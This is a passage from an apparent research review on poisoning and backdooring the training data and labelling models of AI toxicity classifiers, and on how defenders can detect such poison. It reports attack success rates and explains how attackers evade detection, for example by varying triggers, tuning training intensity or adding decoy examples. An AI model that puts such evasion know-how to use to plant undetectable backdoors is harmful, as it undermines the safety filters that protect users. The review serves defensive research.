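The effect has narrow limits. According to *Phantom Transfer*, it fell almost to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on text from GPT-4o, which fits the idea that teacher and student need to start from the same base model. If the effect worked between any two models, a developer could read every line of a generated dataset without spotting the poison.

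Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A preference for cats passed on best when the size of the addition, called its rank, was 8, and a preference for eagles when it was 64. Much lower or higher ranks weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

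Transfer also depended on the student receiving similar surrounding text in training and in use. At rank 32, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

A classifier would usually meet this last condition, because developers tend to give it the same instructions in training and in use. The other conditions offer more protection. A developer who generates data with one company's model and fine-tunes another's has a different base model, and a developer who trains every parameter should be safe from the effect in the form that Nief and colleagues studied. Using the same open model as both generator and base would be riskiest, but a backdoor could then also reach the classifier directly through the model's parameters.

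*Phantom Transfer* shows that poison can pass between models that don't share a base model. A teacher model answered ordinary requests while favouring a political figure, a religion or a country, and the researchers removed the answers that openly referred to the favoured subject. They then trained students from other model families on the rest and asked them 50 questions about their favourites. A Llama model named Ronald Reagan in 74% of its answers after training on Gemma-3's pro-Reagan dataset, and Catholicism in 40% after training on the pro-Catholicism one. For a Qwen model, the figures were 96% and 12%. Students trained on clean data named neither.

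The preference mostly survived when a different model paraphrased every answer, so passing the text through a second, clean generator doesn't reliably remove it. The researchers also made the preference conditional, using half of a 50,000-example dataset to teach four chat models to favour Catholicism when the user mentioned Reagan. The effect was weaker for prompts that mentioned only the United States. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues report that the reverse pairing failed and that they don't know what in the data carries the preference.

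The high proportion of poisoned data limits how far these results apply to classifiers. By default, every example in the *Phantom Transfer* datasets came from the biased teacher. The post reports that the attack had no effect when the researchers mixed poisoned answers to open-ended prompts with an equal number of clean answers. One commenter suggested that every clean example counteracts the attack because it targets the model's general attitude, whereas clean examples that lack a rare trigger don't weaken a backdoor.

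PersonaHate used eight generators. If they contributed equally and one was biased, its text would make up 12.5% of the data, well below the shares at which the *Phantom Transfer* attack worked. A developer with only one generator gets no such dilution, because a biased generator would write the entire dataset.

It is also unclear how a hidden preference would affect a classifier. The student models in these experiments expressed their preferences when answering open questions. A toxicity classifier chooses between two labels, and it learns the boundary between them from thousands of examples. A generator's bias in favour of a group might make the classifier slightly more lenient towards text praising that group, but this is very different from a rule that lets through any harmful text containing a trigger. *Phantom Transfer* and Nief and colleagues tested chat models, not toxicity classifiers.

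### When the labelling model is poisoned

Poison can also reach the classifier through its labels. Some developers use a language model to label the training texts or to check labels from another source. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that evaluate text, lists safety filtering among such models' uses. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the labelling model can get harmful text labelled "harmless" without changing the text.

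In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed how easily such a model can be backdoored. They poisoned 10% of the training data for a judge that rates chatbots' answers from 1 to 5. Success depended on how much control the attacker had over the data. An attacker who could add a trigger to good answers but not change their ratings got the top rating for 1 of 80 poor answers. One who could also change the ratings, but only on randomly selected examples, got the top rating for 25% of poor answers. One who could choose which examples to change got it for 93.8%.

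They then poisoned a small guard model from Meta's Llama family, again with 10% of the training data. The share of unsafe texts it labelled safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary text stayed at 92.7%. (Their abstract gives 89%, but the detailed results don't support it.) Much of the 82.9% isn't due to the poison, since the rate was already 45.0% without it. The poisoned model missed about 69% of the unsafe texts that the clean model would have caught.

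Tong and colleagues did not train a classifier on the poisoned model's labels, but the simple classifier gives an idea of what would happen. Suppose a developer has the guard model label a collection of forum posts, including 50 similar harmful posts that an attacker wrote to contain the trigger. With enough training, the classifier's average score for these 50 posts approaches the share of them labelled "harmful". The clean guard model labels 55% of them "harmful", so they score about 0.55, above a threshold of 0.50. The poisoned one labels only 17% "harmful", so they score about 0.17 and pass.

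The attack thus gives an outsider control over the labels, which outsiders usually lack. It still requires texts that contain the trigger. If a clean generator writes all the training texts, a rare trigger won't appear in them, and the labelling model's backdoor stays inactive. The danger is greatest for developers who collect real posts and use a language model only to label them.

An attacker could do without a trigger by teaching the labelling model to label all abuse of a particular group as harmless. In a dataset that covers 13 groups equally, this could affect up to a thirteenth of the harmful examples, and the classifier would probably learn the same error. But anyone could exploit the gap, not only the attacker, and an ordinary test that reports results by group would reveal it.

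## Whether the defender can find a backdoor

A developer who generates the training data can in principle read every example. Whether they find the poisoned ones depends on how much of the dataset they check, and on whether those examples look wrong to the person or program checking them. Poisoned examples usually have the wrong label, which should make them easier to find.

### Reading a random sample

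Bowers and colleagues treat spot checks of random examples as one of the ordinary ways a developer might notice poisoning. If k of N examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads n at random, the chance of coming across at least one is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

The table applies this to 32 poisoned examples, the number that was enough at every dataset size in Anthropic's main experiment. The last row uses the size of HaloGuard's corpus and assumes that 32 would be enough there too, which nobody has tested.

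| Size of dataset | Chance after reading 500 | Chance after reading 1,000 | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 87% | 98% | About 750 |
| 33,000 | 38% | 62% | About 3,100 |
| 1.26 million | 1.3% | 2.5% | About 118,000 |

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, so every clean example the developer adds makes the poison harder to find. For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example, someone has to read about 9% of the dataset, whatever its size. At 30 seconds a text, that takes about six hours for the smallest set in the table and nearly 1,000 hours for the largest. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data instead, spot checks would work equally well at any size. At 0.4%, a set of 33,000 would contain 132 poisoned examples, and reading 500 texts would still turn one up 87% of the time.

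The reviewer also has to recognise that a poisoned example was planted. If half of the 500 examples were labelled harmless and about 5% of those labels were wrong, as in ToxiGen's ordinarily sampled text, the reviewer would see about a dozen accidental errors and might well correct a single poisoned example as if it were another. Two wrongly labelled examples with the same odd phrase would be much more suspicious, but the chance of drawing two or more such examples from the set of 33,000 is only about 9%.

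### Checking every example automatically

A defender can have a program check the whole file, and some programs look for text that a language model rates as unlikely. Liang and colleagues tested one that measures how predictable each short stretch of a training example is and flags sudden changes. It found 87.2% of the poisoned examples when the researchers inserted the attacker's text at random places, but only 29.2% when they chose the places more carefully and wrapped the text in fitting sentences. In both cases it also flagged 13.6% of the clean examples, so in the second case it was only about twice as likely to flag a poisoned example as a clean one.

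Specialist vocabulary causes a similar problem. *SCOUT* (2025) built triggers from ordinary healthcare terms and found that they defeat detectors that look for unusual language. The training data for a biology classifier is full of such terms.

A defender could also discard the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that poison takes longer to learn than clean data. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), removing the hardest half of a dataset of 10,000 examples eliminated only 48% of the poisoned ones, no better than chance. That attack trained a chat model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers suspect that the poisoned examples were easy to learn because the model could already refuse. The method might work better on a classifier's data, because a "harmless" label on a dangerous question contradicts what a base model has learned.

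Counting phrases is simpler and may work better against a fixed trigger. *Phantom Transfer* reports a test on a dataset with an ordinary backdoor, where comparing word frequencies with those of a reference dataset caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A long phrase that occurs in 32 of 33,000 examples, all 32 labelled harmless, should stand out in such a count. An attacker can avoid this by varying the trigger between examples.

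### Relabelling by an independent model

A second language model can also read each text and judge whether its label is right. This works on human-written posts too, but a generated example comes with the rule it was written to illustrate, so the second model can judge the text against that rule.

In the same test, a language model that looked for suspicious examples, without information about how the attack worked, also caught all of the ordinary poison. It wrongly flagged 6.0% of the other examples. At those rates, a developer with 33,000 examples would have to read about 2,000, including all 32 poisoned ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about two poisoned examples.

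In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4. It could inspect the fine-tuning dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of eight attacks and five benign datasets. With every tool available, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

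This figure is fragile, because a 1% false-alarm rate across 100 innocent audits allows only one false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the detection rate fell to 6.2%.

One of the eight attacks, which resembles the insider's problem, hid harmful examples among 990 ordinary ones, so that 1% of the data was harmful. An auditor that viewed a few lines at a time usually missed them, but it found them after a cheaper model had read the whole dataset in chunks of 100 and copied out anything suspicious. A basic audit without this step cost about $1, while fine-tuning cost $120 on average.

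These were chat models. A toxicity dataset would be harder to audit because much of its text is supposed to be harmful. The auditor can't simply report alarming text and has to compare every text with its label. The auditor may also refuse to read the data. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the larger Opus 4 made it decline chemical, biological and nuclear material.

Relabelling misses poisoned examples that are correctly labelled. It also fails if the labelling model is itself backdoored, or if the trigger's wording leads it to the wrong label, as the phrase in Anthropic's experiment might. Poison is hardest to find when the text looks harmless. The judge in *Phantom Transfer* found at most 5.8% of such examples, even when the researchers told it the attacker's target and method.

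### Examining the trained classifier

A developer can also search the finished model for a backdoor. One family of detectors tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a toxicity classifier, the detector takes harmful texts x and looks for a string t that minimises

average over x of −log p("harmless" | x with t added)

One kind of detector looks for a short string that makes the classifier pass most of a set of harmful texts, and reports a backdoor if it finds one. Alternatively, the defender can train many clean and poisoned models, then train a detector to tell them apart by statistics of their parameters.

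Yan and colleagues evaluated two detectors of the first kind, PICCOLO and DBS, and one of the second, Meta Classifier. On a standard benchmark, these detectors had caught between 69% and 81% of backdoored models. The researchers then planted their own backdoors in classifiers for film reviews and hate speech. They used a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, and varied how intensively they trained the classifier on the poisoned data.

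| Training | Share poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once the trigger worked on 70% of texts |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once the trigger worked on 70% of texts |

Aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. Conservative training also made it harder to detect in 12. On the hate-speech data, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Rare-word triggers were relatively easy to detect, but PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors in the film-review classifiers, even after moderate training.

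The two kinds of training defeat the search in different ways. After conservative training, the classifier has learned the trigger only weakly, so a detector may find the right string and still not recognise it as a backdoor. After aggressive training, the exact trigger works but similar strings have almost no effect, so they can't guide the search towards it.

Yan and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model and then releases it. An insider who only adds examples to a dataset can't choose the learning rate or the stopping point. The developer knows both and could train clean and poisoned reference models under the same conditions, which should help a detector like Meta Classifier. But 32 examples among 33,000 are only 0.1% of the data, well below the shares in this study.

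Newer detectors do better on some backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for models whose parameters are public. The scanner has the suspect model produce text, looks for fragments of poisoned training data that the model memorised, and tests recurring strings as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 20%.

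The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a series of novels. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

The method may also work poorly on classifiers. Training a classifier only to output a label encourages less memorisation of the training texts than training a chat model does, and many small classifiers can't generate text.

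*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, assumes a defender who has the model but neither its training data nor a clean version for comparison. The developer of a classifier trained on synthetic data has the data and can train a comparison model, so results on such benchmarks may understate what that developer could find.

### Catching the trigger in use

A developer who can't find the backdoor may still be able to catch texts that use it. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied classifiers that give a short explanation with each label. An ordinary backdoor changes the label without teaching the model a matching explanation, so the explanation tends to have little to do with the text. They score this as

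drift = 1 − max(word overlap, similarity to the closest clause)

Word overlap is the share of the explanation's content words that also appear in the text. The defender measures drift on 256 clean examples and sends any text with an unusually high score to a person.

With the new method, 1.3% to 1.9% of triggered texts in a toxicity dataset got the attacker's label and escaped review, across two base models and four kinds of trigger. With an older method, which checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer, 89% to 100% did. The new method also flagged 2.5% to 3.7% of clean texts, so a forum with 10,000 messages a day would have roughly 250 to 370 extra messages to review.

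An attacker who knows about the check can train the explanations too. Liu and Zou tested this only on news topics, where a more elaborate version of the check still missed 46% to 63% of triggered texts while flagging 10% of clean ones. The check also requires a classifier that outputs explanations, and many return only a score.

### Records, regeneration and a trusted copy

The pipeline that generates a dataset can record the rule, the prompt, the generator version, and a digital fingerprint of the text and label for every example. A program can then compare the finished dataset with these records in seconds and list every example that someone added or altered. The 32 examples in Anthropic's experiment were added to the dataset, so they would have had no matching record.

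*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security and language models, recommends cryptographic signatures and tracking of data sources, but notes that the size and diversity of modern datasets make it hard to verify every source. A synthetic pipeline has far fewer sources to verify. Keeping the records takes little effort, but they need to be stored where the people who edit the dataset can't change them. There appears to be no published test of how well this works for a toxicity classifier. The method would miss anything that entered through a tampered prompt, generator or seed text, because the pipeline would record those examples as genuine.

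The developer can discard the dataset and generate a new one from the same constitution with a different model. This removes poison that an insider added to the old file or that came from the old generator. Poison in the constitution or the prompts would survive, as would any that both generators share.

The closest evidence comes from paraphrasing and is mixed. When another model rewrote every answer in the *Phantom Transfer* datasets, one student's rate of naming the favoured subject fell from 78% to 24%, but another rate rose from 36% to 52%. Generating fresh data with a second model should work better, because that model is never given the poisoned text, but this is untested. The main drawback may be lower quality. ToxiCraft's results got much worse with a weaker generator, and few models will write the harmful half of the data.

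A developer with two datasets can also train a classifier on each and compare their decisions on live traffic. A toxic text with the trigger would pass the poisoned classifier, but the clean one would probably flag it. The developer would have to run both classifiers and also look into disagreements that a backdoor didn't cause.

**Retraining from a trusted copy.** If the developer has kept an earlier version of the dataset, they can compare it with the current one to find every change, and retrain the base model on the old version to remove any backdoor that came from later changes. Fine-tuning takes much less time than reading through the data, which can take weeks. But the developer loses the improvements made since the copy, including responses to new jailbreaks, and the copy doesn't help if the poison predates it or is in the base model. The developer must also either suspect a problem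 or retrain as a routine precaution.

### Why red-teaming is a weak test

Red-teamers find weaknesses by trying many wordings and building on those that almost work, but a secret trigger may give them no partial successes to build on. If the trigger contains 20 random letters and digits, there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, so thousands of hours of guessing would be very unlikely to find it. The long red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers is good evidence about jailbreaks that people can discover, but it could not have ruled out such a trigger.

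Some backdoors are less precise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors in two chat models. Red-teamers might find a backdoor that broad by accident. Bowers and colleagues suggest automating the search by having a language model repeatedly guess the trigger, using the classifier's probabilities as feedback. They did not test this, and it would work only if near misses changed those probabilities at least slightly.

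An attacker can try to remove that effect. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the researchers paired each poisoned example with a correctly labeled harmful text containing an altered version of the trigger. This often preserved the classifier's robustness, so red-teamers would have less to notice. But it took 256 poisoned examples instead of about 32. With that many, a reviewer who read 500 of the 33,000 examples would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned.

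The attacker doesn't always face this trade-off. When 1% of the clean training examples already contained correctly labelled prompt injections, about 32 poisoned examples were still enough, and the loss of robustness was often small. Developers have good reasons to include such examples themselves.

Automated red-teaming has also had limited success. In *Phantom Transfer*, ratings from Petri, a program that uses one language model to question another, barely distinguished poisoned chat models from a clean one. Asking models directly about their favourite things exposed those with a constant bias, but worked much less well when the bias depended on a trigger.

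### Who can change the dataset

Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting access to the fine-tuning data. This is the only measure discussed here that acts before the data is poisoned, so it doesn't depend on recognising a trigger. No experiment has measured its effect, and it can't stop people whose job is to edit the dataset from poisoning it.

Restricting who can change the data matters more than restricting who can read it. A developer could let several people inspect the dataset but require a second person to approve each change. The reviewer would then see 32 new examples on their own instead of having to find them among 33,000. Bowers and colleagues mention this kind of review but leave it to future work. Review would be less effective in a pipeline that adds thousands of generated examples at a time, because the reviewer would read only a sample. The approval requirement would also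 have to cover the constitution, the generation prompts and any AI system that can edit them.
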